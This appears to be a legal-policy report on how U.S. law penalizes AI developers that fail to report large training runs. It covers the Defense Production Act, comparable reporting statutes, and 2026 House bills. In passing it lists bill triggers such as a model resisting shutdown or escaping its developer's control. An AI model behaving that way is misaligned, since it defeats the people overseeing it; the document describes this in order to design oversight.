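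The penalty is even easier to challenge. The two-year period after the DPA expires appears in section 705(a), which creates the power, not in section 705(c), which creates the crime. If the DPA expires on 11 December and BIS sends a survey in January, a company that ignores the survey could argue that no criminal penalty was in force when it refused. Since courts resolve serious doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor, a prosecutor would be unwise to bring that case.

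A subpoena might remain enforceable during a lapse, because the procedure for enforcing one is part of section 705(a) itself and could last for the extra two years along with the power to ask for information. The separate power to seek an injunction, in section 706(a), has no such extension. The government's best chance of getting a training-run report during a lapse would therefore be a subpoena followed by contempt fines, if a judge accepted that the report concerned something the expired law still covered.

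### Violations before a lapse

If any part of the DPA, or a rule or order under it, expires or is revoked, section 706(b) still lets prosecutors start or continue a case against a company for an offense it committed before that date. A general federal law, 1 U.S.C. 109, similarly preserves penalties under temporary statutes that have expired, but section 706(b) also covers rules and orders.

Suppose BIS had finalized its quarterly reporting rule, the rule had stayed in force, and a developer with a large training run had deliberately skipped three notices. Skipping the first, due on 15 July 2025, would have been a crime because the DPA was in effect, and the lapse in October would not have changed that. Skipping the second, due on 15 October during the lapse, would probably not have been a crime. Congress could not have made it one by renewing the DPA in November, because the Constitution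 forbids punishing people for conduct that was not criminal when it happened. Skipping the third, due on 15 January 2026, two weeks before the next expiry date, would have been a crime. The lapse would have reduced the likely maximum fine from $600,000 to $400,000.

BIS could have repaired some of the damage by demanding the October information again once the DPA was back in force. If the company had refused, it would have committed a new offense.

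Under the same rule, a company that willfully ignored the January 2024 AI survey could still face charges. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so they would have until about early 2029. Prosecution is unlikely, though, because the Justice Department would have to charge a company for ignoring a program that the President has since abolished.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

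In April 2026, the House Committee on Financial Services approved H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would end the run of short renewals by moving the sunset date to 30 September 2031. It would also renumber section 705 as section 305 and raise the section's stated maximum fine to $100,000, both for companies that refuse to report and for officials who break the confidentiality rule. It would keep the one-year prison term and the word "willfully", and would add no civil penalty.

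The bill's changes to the underlying power matter more. It deletes the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, so the President could demand only information necessary to carry out the DPA. For industry studies, it allows the President to obtain only "essential" information. It also bars using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, which it defines to include details whose disclosure could embarrass or inconvenience an individual. A developer might cite that rule if BIS asked for the names and backgrounds of employees with access to a model's weights.

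The bill would thus raise the stated fine for refusing a demand while making it easier to argue that the demand was unlawful. But it would also help the government by adding public health emergency preparedness to the DPA's definition of national defense, which would strengthen the case for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bill would also create a subcommittee to analyze how emerging technology affects national defense. The subcommittee would consider artificial intelligence among other fields, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the bill gives it no power to make companies report.

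Civil actions against a DPA measure would have to be filed in the D.C. Circuit. A developer in San Francisco could no longer sue in a local court, and the government would face one set of precedents instead of several. The restriction applies only to civil actions, so a company on trial for withholding a report could apparently still argue that the demand was invalid.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June the House bill's text was submitted as an amendment in a file labeled for the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), so it could become law as part of that larger bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

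### The control number

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act (44 U.S.C. 3512), a company cannot be penalized for failing to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. The same protection applies if the agency fails to tell people that they need not answer a request without a number. A company can raise this defense at any stage of a case, even if it ignored the request on purpose.

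Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a missing control number is a defense in criminal cases. In *United States v. Smith* (1989), the Ninth Circuit reversed the convictions of miners who had worked in a national forest without filing a plan of operations, because the Forest Service's requirement had no control number. The act also defines "penalty" to include court orders as well as fines, so a missing number could block an injunction under section 706 of the Defense Production Act.

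Courts have made an exception when Congress itself creates the duty to report. For example, they have refused to let people escape prosecution for not filing tax returns by pointing to a defect in the form, since the tax laws already require a return. BIS could not rely on that exception, because section 705 requires developers to report only once the government asks.

BIS planned to reuse the OMB control number from its industrial base surveys, which was quicker than seeking a new one. The existing approval suited this use because it covers surveys of many industries with different questions, and a few notices from AI companies would barely have added to the 28,000 forms that OMB already expected.

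The plan had a weakness, however, because an agency needs fresh approval before it substantially changes a collection that OMB has cleared. A developer could argue that a permanent quarterly filing, with follow-up questions about dangerous behavior, was very different from an occasional survey of manufacturers. BIS could have met this objection by submitting the AI questions to OMB for review before the first notices were due. Approvals also expire, normally within three years, so BIS would have had to keep renewing its approval as long as it wanted to enforce the rule.

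The Paperwork Reduction Act generally covers identical questions put to ten or more people or organizations, and BIS might have surveyed fewer AI companies than that. But under OMB's regulations, any reporting requirement in a general rule counts as reaching ten or more, which would have included the quarterly notices. A survey sent to most of an industry is also presumed to reach ten or more unless the agency shows otherwise, so BIS would have been unwise to send the AI survey without an OMB control number.

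The government can prevent this defense fairly easily. The act also does not apply to an investigation of a particular company, so if BIS discovered that its survey form lacked a valid number, it could open an investigation into a developer that had not answered and serve a subpoena. The developer would escape punishment for ignoring the survey but would probably still have to hand over the information.

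### Whether the DPA covers AI safety

A developer could argue more broadly that the government was using a law about military supply to regulate the safety of a commercial product. The DPA exists to ensure that the country can produce what it needs for its defense. BIS's chip survey served that purpose because it covered who makes chips and what would help them make more in the United States. A question about whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon seems aimed instead at protecting the public from the product. The developer could add that Congress authorized "industry studies", and that a quarterly filing with no end date is supervision rather than a study.

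BIS answers in the proposed rule that the defense industry cannot depend on an unreliable model, so it treats safety as part of the quality of the supply. For the same reason, an army needs to know whether its shells explode in the barrel as well as how many it can buy.

That argument works better for some questions than for others. Training plans and computing clusters are measures of industrial capacity, so questions about them resemble an ordinary survey. Questions about the security of a model's weights are also easy to defend, since a rival country that stole the weights would gain the same capability. Tests for unreliable behavior bear on whether the military could use the model. Questions about tests of what a criminal could do with the model are the hardest to justify, because a model might be dependable for the army and still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

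For those tests the government would do better to rely on the DPA's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could help someone shut down a power grid has an obvious connection to both. A developer could reply that the definition refers to "programs" for these purposes, and that not every threat to public safety justifies collecting information. If courts accepted the government's reading without limit, BIS could demand safety tests from makers of cars, drugs or fertilizer.

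The wording of section 705 favors the government. The phrase "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" does not suggest a limit to one-time surveys, and Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, not that it is limited to them. The government could also rely on the President's discretion, at least until Congress passes H.R. 7688.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions would help a developer challenge the reporting duty. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it required judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Both decisions would have helped more if BIS had tried to license or stop training runs. Requiring a few thousand hours of confidential paperwork from at most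 15 companies is a modest use of power, and *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave a decision to an agency's discretion, as section 705 apparently does.

The government would probably have won a challenge to its questions about training plans, clusters and security, but it might have lost on some of the questions about misuse. No court is known to have ruled on any of these questions before Trump revoked the order. A judge could have rejected some questions without rejecting the rest, so a developer that won on some of them could still have had to report its training run.

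### How legal doubt protects a company that refuses

If a court decides that BIS had no power to make a demand, ignoring it was not a crime. A developer may benefit from that argument even if it eventually loses. If its outside lawyers had advised in writing that the questions went beyond the DPA, and respected scholars agreed, a jury might doubt that anyone at the company knew it was unlawful to withhold the report.

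Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cheek*, an honest misreading of the law is a defense, but a constitutional objection is not. A claim that BIS exceeded the DPA falls somewhere between the two, so the outcome is hard to predict. The company could present its claim as a mistake about what the DPA requires. Prosecutors would answer that the company had read and understood the demand and decided it was invalid, which is closer to what Cheek did when he concluded that the income tax was unconstitutional. The Court also noted that Cheek could have paid the tax and challenged it in court. A developer could similarly ask a judge to block the demand before the deadline.

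The company's conduct would therefore matter a great deal. It would be very difficult to convict a company that told BIS of its objection, filed a lawsuit and answered the questions it considered lawful. If a company said nothing and produced a legal opinion only after prosecutors contacted it, the opinion would look like an invented excuse. To rely on its lawyers' advice, the company would also have to show that it had given them all the facts, and to reveal communications it could otherwise keep secret.

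Legal doubt offers much less protection against a court order, because a judge deciding whether to enforce a subpoena would settle the disputed question. After that ruling, other developers could no longer easily claim they believed the same demand was unlawful. The government would therefore have good reason to test a new reporting duty in a civil case before prosecuting anyone.

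## How other federal reporting laws punish failure to report

Many other federal laws require companies to give the government information, and four are useful comparisons with section 705. One creates almost the same crime. The other three let the government seek civil penalties, so it can punish a company without a criminal trial.

The table shows the maximum penalties as of December 2026. Criminal fines are for companies and prison terms are for individuals.

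| Law | What companies must report | Must the failure be willful? | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty | Who imposes it | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Information demanded under the DPA | Yes | None | Probably $200,000; one year | Criminal court | 11 December 2026, unless renewed |
| 10 U.S.C. 4818 | Information about the defense industry | Yes | None | $200,000; one year | Criminal court | No |
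| 22 U.S.C. 3105 | International investment and trade in services | Only for the crime | $5,911 to $59,114 | Probably $200,000; one year | Federal court | No |
| 15 U.S.C. 18a | Large mergers, before they close | No | $53,088 a day | None | Federal court | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 4819 | Information required by export rules | Only for the crime | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction | $1 million; 20 years | Commerce Department (civil), criminal court | No |

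Agencies normally raise their civil penalties every year to match inflation. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget director told them to keep the 2025 amounts because the government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data. The yearly adjustment does not apply to criminal fines, so the $10,000 fine in section 705 has lost more than half its value since 1992.

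### A similar power that does not expire

Most of 10 U.S.C. 4818, *Data collection authority of President*, matches section 705 almost word for word, including the one-year maximum prison term for willful refusal. Congress added section 4818 in 1992, the same year it raised the fine in section 705.

The penalty in section 4818 differs mainly in that it gives no dollar figure. A person who refuses "shall be fined under title 18", which contains the general sentencing law, so a company could not argue that its maximum fine was $10,000. A company charged under section 705 might cite this contrast as evidence that Congress meant that section's $10,000 figure to be a real limit, but the general fines would probably still apply.

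Section 4818 could have supported only part of the AI reporting duty. The President may use it only to administer or enforce six chapters of military law, which mainly concern the industries and technologies that supply the armed forces. Questions about how many companies could build advanced models and how much computing power they had would fit that purpose fairly well. Asking whether a model could help a criminal make a biological weapon would be much harder to justify. The DPA's broader definition of national defense at least gives the government an argument for such questions.

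Section 4818 would also have been less convenient for BIS. BIS's survey regulation is based on the DPA, so the President would have had to issue regulations on the use of section 4818. The section also lacks the DPA's procedures for enforcing a subpoena and seeking an injunction. But it has no end date. If the DPA lapses on 11 December, the President could still use section 4818 to ask AI companies about their industrial capacity, and a company that willfully refused could not claim that the penalty had expired.

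### A civil penalty for an unanswered survey

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, another Commerce Department agency, surveys companies about international investment and trade in services. Under 22 U.S.C. 3105, a company that fails to provide required information faces a civil penalty, even if it just forgot. Congress set the range at $2,500 to $25,000 in 1990, according to the U.S. Code. Adjusted for inflation, the range is now $5,911 to $59,114, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*.

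The agency cannot impose this penalty itself. The government has to sue in a federal district court, where the judge can fine the company, order it to provide the information, or both. Under the DPA, the government would need a criminal case to punish the missed report and a separate civil case to obtain it.

Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same stated $10,000 fine and one-year prison term as section 705. The general sentencing law probably raises this fine too. The provision expressly covers any officer, director, employee or agent who "knowingly participates" in the company's violation. Section 705 has no such clause, so prosecutors would have to charge an executive under the general law on accomplices.

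This law is a close model for a BIS survey because it backs a similar questionnaire from the same department. Its maximum civil penalty is less than the $67,000 that a year of AI reporting might cost each company. But a company could not avoid the penalty by showing that its failure to report was careless, and it would still have to answer after paying if the judge also ordered it to.

### Daily penalties for unreported mergers

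The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large mergers and acquisitions and then wait before closing them (*Premerger notification and waiting period*, 15 U.S.C. 18a). The wait gives the agencies time to examine whether a deal would harm competition.

A company that violates the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act can owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. Mondaq's *Revised Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds and Filing Fees Take Effect February 17, 2026* notes that officers, directors and partners can also be liable, and that a court can order compliance. Failing to file is not a crime under the act, but prosecutors can use other laws against someone who lies in a filing.

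The largest penalty so far involves the private equity firm KKR. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR over at least 16 transactions. It alleged that KKR had altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents from its filings for ten, and made no filing for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). Some deals fall into more than one of these groups.

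Wachtell Lipton reported that the government sought more than $650 million. At the current daily rate, that equals about 12,000 days of violations across the 16 deals. KKR called any omissions "minor, unintentional and irrelevant" and challenged the constitutionality of the document rules. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement that also ended a related criminal investigation. The court approved the initial agreement two days later (Medina, Whittaker and Lang, 2026, *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*). The Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) provided for a 60-day public comment period before final judgment.

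Proof that KKR's omissions were unintentional would have been a complete defense to a charge under section 705, but in a premerger case it can only reduce the penalty. The government also did not have to show that the missing information caused any harm, and neither agency claimed that KKR's deals had reduced competition.

Civil penalties can also be slow. In this case, the government sued more than two years after the last deal and settled 19 months later. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time.

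Another case from 2026 resembles a developer dividing its training into phases to stay below a reporting threshold. Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, agreed to buy JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus possible later payments, when the filing threshold was $119.5 million. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Edwards also invested $25 million in Genesis as part of the same arrangement, which brought the total above the threshold. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. Both denied wrongdoing.

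The FTC generally does not seek the penalty the law allows from a first-time violator that reports its own mistake, files the missing notice and explains what happened, according to Dechert's *FTC Raises Maximum Civil Penalty to $40,000*. This partly answers the objection that a civil penalty for AI reporting would punish honest errors. However, this leniency is at the FTC's discretion, whereas the word "willfully" in section 705 protects companies by law.

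### BIS's own penalties for export violations

BIS has much stronger powers when it enforces the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers sensitive goods, software and technology sent abroad. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, ignoring any reporting or recordkeeping requirement in the export rules is unlawful, and a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

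For violations that are not willful, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but it does not need the Justice Department to sue. It can also revoke the company's export license or bar the company from exporting controlled items, which could cost a company with large foreign sales far more than the fine.

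The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets BIS demand and inspect records and issue subpoenas. A good compliance program ordinarily counts in a company's favor when the department sets a civil penalty.

The Commerce Department may bar a person from exporting for up to ten years after certain convictions, including one under 18 U.S.C. 1001 for making a false statement to the government. A developer convicted under that statute of sending BIS a false training-run report could therefore lose the right to export. A conviction under section 705 for sending no report is not among the listed convictions.

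The 2018 act has no expiry date. Its predecessor lapsed, and Presidents used emergency powers to keep the export rules in force until Congress passed the 2018 act.

The maximum penalties of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison also apply to someone who knowingly sends forbidden weapons technology to a hostile country, so a court would presumably treat a missing or late report much more leniently. A penalty based on transaction value would also be hard to apply to a training run, because a developer that trains its own model may not have sold anything.

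### Four missed notices under each law

The table compares the laws by applying each one's penalties to the earlier example of a company that missed four quarterly notices, assuming that each notice counts separately. If the company sends all four on 31 January, they are 291, 200, 108 and 16 days late, for a total of 615 days. For a willful failure, the table gives the criminal fine if the law has one.

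| Law supplying the penalty | Careless failure | Willful failure |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 10 U.S.C. 4818 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 22 U.S.C. 3105 | $236,456 | $800,000 |
| 15 U.S.C. 18a | $32.6 million | $32.6 million |
| 50 U.S.C. 4819 | $1.5 million | $4 million |

For a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, section 705's lack of a civil penalty is a bigger weakness than the size of its fine. At the earlier illustrative 7% chance of punishment, the expected fine was $56,000, less than the assumed $67,000 cost of reporting. The civil penalty from the investment surveys is less than a third of the full section 705 fine, but the government would not have to prove willfulness or meet the criminal standard of proof. If that raised the chance of punishment to 30%, the expected penalty would be about $71,000, so reporting would be cheaper.

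The size of the penalty matters more when a company has a valuable secret. If withholding the notices is worth $5 million to the developer, neither section 705 nor the investment-survey penalty would deter it, even if punishment were certain. The daily penalty would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 15%. But companies often pay much less than the maximum. Edwards paid about a quarter of its maximum, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). At that rate the developer would owe about $8.2 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 61% to deter it.

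### Whether higher maximums lead to better reporting

These cases do not show that raising a maximum penalty makes more companies report. In 2016 the FTC raised the daily maximum for premerger violations from $16,000 to $40,000. KKR's alleged violations came five or six years later and Edwards's came eight years later, so the increase did not stop every violation. But it may have persuaded other companies to file, and those companies would not appear in enforcement cases.

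There is some evidence that companies compare the penalty with the cost of filing. In a 1997 case, the FTC alleged that two car-parts makers, Mahle and Metal Leve, had made that comparison and then deliberately avoided filing, according to FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance*. They agreed to pay the maximum penalty. If the allegation was right, the possible daily penalty had not been enough to make them file, perhaps because they expected to pay less or not to be caught.

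BIS's chip survey had a high response rate without a civil penalty, but the companies had other reasons to answer, so the survey is only weak evidence that a low maximum penalty is enough to get companies to report.

Researchers could study whether companies reported a larger share of qualifying mergers after the 2016 increase, but they would have difficulty counting the mergers that companies never reported. The FTC found the Edwards violation only while investigating a different deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*. A training run would often be harder to discover than a merger, because it can take place inside one company without changing who owns anything. The same daily penalty might therefore deter AI developers less than it deters merging companies.

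## What a dedicated AI reporting law would need to add

Congress could fix most of section 705's weaknesses with a short AI law. It would need to include a lasting duty to report training runs, a penalty that covers careless failures to report, and an agency able to find unreported runs. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day but would not require developers to tell the government when they train a model.

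### A duty in the law itself

Under section 705, a developer has to report only after the executive branch asks. If Congress put the duty to report in a separate statute, a President could decline to enforce it but could not revoke it, and the duty would not expire when the DPA does. Developers could no longer argue that questions about criminal misuse fall outside a law on military supply. They would also probably lose the control-number defense, which does not cover duties that Congress itself creates.

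The law would have to specify when the duty to report begins. A "planned" run is hard to define, since a company may discuss ten runs and carry out two. Congress could instead require notice 30 days before any run that the company expects to pass 10^26 operations, and within a week after a run unexpectedly passes that number.

The law would also have to specify which training counts toward the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and other later training together with the original run, which BIS's proposed rule did not do. Under the Act, a developer could no longer avoid reporting by keeping each phase of training under 10^26 operations.

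A training notice is cheap, though companies would still object to the burden. Under the earlier assumptions, BIS's quarterly reports would have cost each company about $67,000 a year, or 0.05% of the cost of one training run at the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's audits and outside evaluations would cost much more. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, defended it as applying only to a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

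A more serious drawback is that a threshold fixed by Congress will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. If a new method halved the computation needed, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take 7.5 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. Congress could allow changes in both directions and set a minimum, such as 10^25 operations, so that the department could not extend the reporting duty to small companies.

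Some lawmakers would rather have the law expire, which would force Congress to review it. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit rules would have ended after three years. An expiry date would bring back one of the DPA's main problems, the risk that the reporting authority lapses. Congress could get the same review by requiring a report on the law every few years.

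### A penalty for careless failures

A civil penalty would apply even to a developer that forgot a deadline. What the developer knew would affect the size of the penalty, but not whether it had broken the law.

Congress would have to decide who imposes the penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. Attorney General would sue in court. State attorneys general who chose to receive the reports could also sue, so a federal administration that disliked the law could not stop enforcement by doing nothing. But the administration could still file its own case, which would pause the state's case, and then settle on lenient terms.

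The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead let the Commerce Department impose penalties itself after offering the company a hearing. This would probably be faster, since the department would not have to wait for prosecutors to take up the case, but the penalties would be easier to challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud without giving the defendant a jury trial. A developer could make the same argument, though it would be weaker, because the Court relied on how closely the agency's case resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit, and a case over a missed training report does not resemble any traditional lawsuit.

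### An amount that grows

A daily penalty, unlike the fine in section 705, gives a company a reason to file its report even after it has missed the deadline.

Congress could also tie the penalty to the company's revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed civil penalties based on global annual revenue, rising with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and Quartz (2026). At a rate of 1%, for example, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe $200 million, but a new company with $1 million in revenue would owe only $10,000, even if it had raised billions from investors and trained an equally powerful model.

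The cost of the unreported run might be a better basis for the penalty. A daily penalty of 1% would come to $2.8 million for the $280 million run in the earlier example, whether or not the company had any customers. But the government would have to establish the cost, which the company would have every reason to dispute, so a flat daily amount would be much easier to apply, though cruder.

### An executive's signature

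A company's engineers may know about a training run while only its lawyers know the reporting rule. Congress could therefore require a named executive to question both groups and certify each report. Chief executives of public companies already certify financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Requiring a signature helps only if the developer has to file a report, and BIS's proposed rule did not require one from developers that had never had anything to report. Congress could require every owner or major user of a large computing cluster to file a report each quarter, even if it had done no reportable training. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement that there was nothing to report could then face a felony charge for lying to the government.

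Executives would probably respond by demanding written assurances from every team and by reporting training runs well below the threshold. A company might also have a junior manager sign and take the blame. The law could require the signature of whoever approves the training budget, and punish only a person who knew the report was false or ignored clear signs that it was.

The FRONTIER Act does not require this kind of certification. Outside auditors and evaluators would have to sign their reports, but a large developer would only have to register the names of three people for officials to contact. The Act's penalties for missed reports apply to companies, not executives, whereas under Section 705 the person responsible could at least get a criminal record.

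### Finding runs that nobody reported

A daily penalty has little effect on a company that expects to keep its training run secret. To find hidden runs, an agency would need information from a source other than the developer, most obviously the computing cluster.

Suppose a developer uses a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the threshold for reporting a cluster under Executive Order 14110. If the cluster runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three reportable training runs. If the developer reported none, the agency would know to ask how it had used the cluster. The developer might have an innocent explanation, because companies use the same chips to serve customers and run small experiments.

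Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the main state laws on advanced AI, in California and New York, require anyone to report clusters. The state laws apply only to developers. A failed California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have covered companies that provide computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes an earlier model bill that included hardware monitoring and a dedicated agency.

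Employees are another source of information, and a single engineer can reveal a training run that occupies a whole data center for months. The June draft would have protected workers who report violations from retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that section. A separate bill from the same sponsor, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has the same purpose.

Any agency would also need staff who can judge whether a company's explanation is plausible. A few officials could read the reports from 15 companies, but investigations require engineers who could earn far more at AI developers. If Congress funded 40 specialists at a total of $400,000 each per year, they would cost $16 million a year, or about $1.1 million per company if the 15 companies covered it through fees.

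The FRONTIER Act is weak on this point. It gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in a one-sentence definition. It authorizes no money for the office, and the registration fees may cover only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations and could not issue subpoenas. The June draft instead gave the work to an existing federal AI center and authorized $100 million a year for three years.

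The bill partly makes up for this with private inspectors. Every large developer would need an annual audit, and the largest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator with access to staff and records. An auditor could easily notice an undisclosed training run, but might be reluctant to upset the developer that chooses and pays it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department stronger tools, including the power to issue subpoenas, inspect records and order companies to produce whatever they left out. These powers would work well once the department suspected a company, but the bill includes no dedicated funding either.

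### Room for honest mistakes

Without the word "willfully", a reporting law could punish a company that made a reasonable mistake about how to count operations. Congress could let developers ask the agency in advance and rely on its written answer. It could also waive the penalty for a company that discovers its own mistake and corrects it within 30 days.

A company might abuse the waiver by hiding a run until it was nearly complete and then claiming to have just discovered the mistake. The waiver should therefore apply only if the company comes forward before the agency asks and can show how the mistake happened. Even with these limits, some companies would get away with a deliberate delay. That seems acceptable, because the waiver would also bring in reports from companies that would otherwise be afraid to admit they were late.

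The two House bills protect companies in different ways. The FRONTIER Act would excuse an inaccurate statement in a published model report if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for a late report. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would have to consider good faith when it set a penalty, and a company could file an incomplete report and add to it later.

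The AI Incident Reporting Act would also generally bar federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it. They could still use it to prevent a danger, or to penalize a failure to report properly. This rule would give companies less reason to hide bad news, but the government would need other evidence to punish a developer for reckless conduct that the developer had reported.

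### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places more duties on "large" developers, which are companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

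The table lists the bill's penalties. Each civil penalty applies whether or not the violation was willful.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing a required model report, incident report, safety plan or audit | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Developing or operating a large model without registering, if the developer is large | $10,000 a day |
| Denying a licensed evaluator access, or not retaining one, if the developer is very large | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
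| Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Willfully disobeying an emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both |

The bill would separately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as attacks with biological or cyber weapons or the model's escape from its developer's control. The prison term applies only to breaches of these orders, so an executive who deliberately withheld a report would not commit a crime under the bill.

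The bill also treats the two kinds of violation differently when the government asks for an injunction. If a company disobeys an emergency order, the court "shall" order it to comply, and the government would not have to show irreparable harm. This is the kind of explicit instruction the Supreme Court looked for in *Hecht*. For a missed report, the bill merely allows the Attorney General to ask for an injunction, so a judge would probably apply the traditional test.

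### Why the bill would not reveal a training run

A developer would have to publish a report on a model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it released the model. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of large models. These summaries might reveal a model before its release, but they would not have to mention a training run that had just begun or the company's plans for the next one.

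Registration comes earlier, since a large developer could not "develop" a model above the threshold without registering. But the form covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a company could register once a year and start several training runs without mentioning any of them.

In the earlier example, a company decided in March to train a model between September and late January. Under BIS's proposed rule, the government would have learned of the plan by 15 April. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might learn nothing specific until the company began using the model internally, probably more than nine months later.

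A smaller developer could go unnoticed by the government even longer. A training run at the threshold would cost about $140 million under the earlier assumptions, so a company could complete several before its spending reached $1 billion. Until then, it would not have to register or send quarterly summaries. The government might learn of a model only when the company released it, unless a serious incident occurred first.

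The bill's preemption clause would also prevent states from filling the gap. States could not make their own rules requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents, and the clause would probably also block a state law requiring notice of training to assess catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's main targets. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in the federal bill, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

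The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor as of 17 September. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

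### Other federal proposals

The table compares the main proposals. Only the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act set detailed daily maximums for missed reports.

| Proposal | Civil penalty | Notice of a training run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for emergency orders | No | In House committees |
| Great American AI Act | Reportedly $1 million per violation | None described | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
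| AI Incident Reporting Act | Up to $2 million a day | No | House bill dated June 2026; later progress unclear |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | Information on request | Senate bill from September 2025; not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | No amount reported | None described | Not introduced; under revision |

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page draft that covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as advanced models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors then turned the draft's rules for advanced models into the shorter FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft.

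Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would have seven days to report certain dangerous events or abilities, such as a theft of model weights, or a model that resists being shut down or could help someone make a biological weapon. An ordinary training run would not qualify. The Commerce Department could by regulation add other "circumstances" related to serious harm, but a company would argue that starting to train a model is not a harm. The duty to report would therefore usually begin after training had produced something alarming.

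Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers join an Energy Department testing program before releasing an advanced model. Developers would also have to give the department information about the model's training on request. The bill sets a minimum penalty instead of a maximum, so a company could not treat a small fine as a routine expense. But a company that answered one day late would owe as much as one that deliberately refused for a day.

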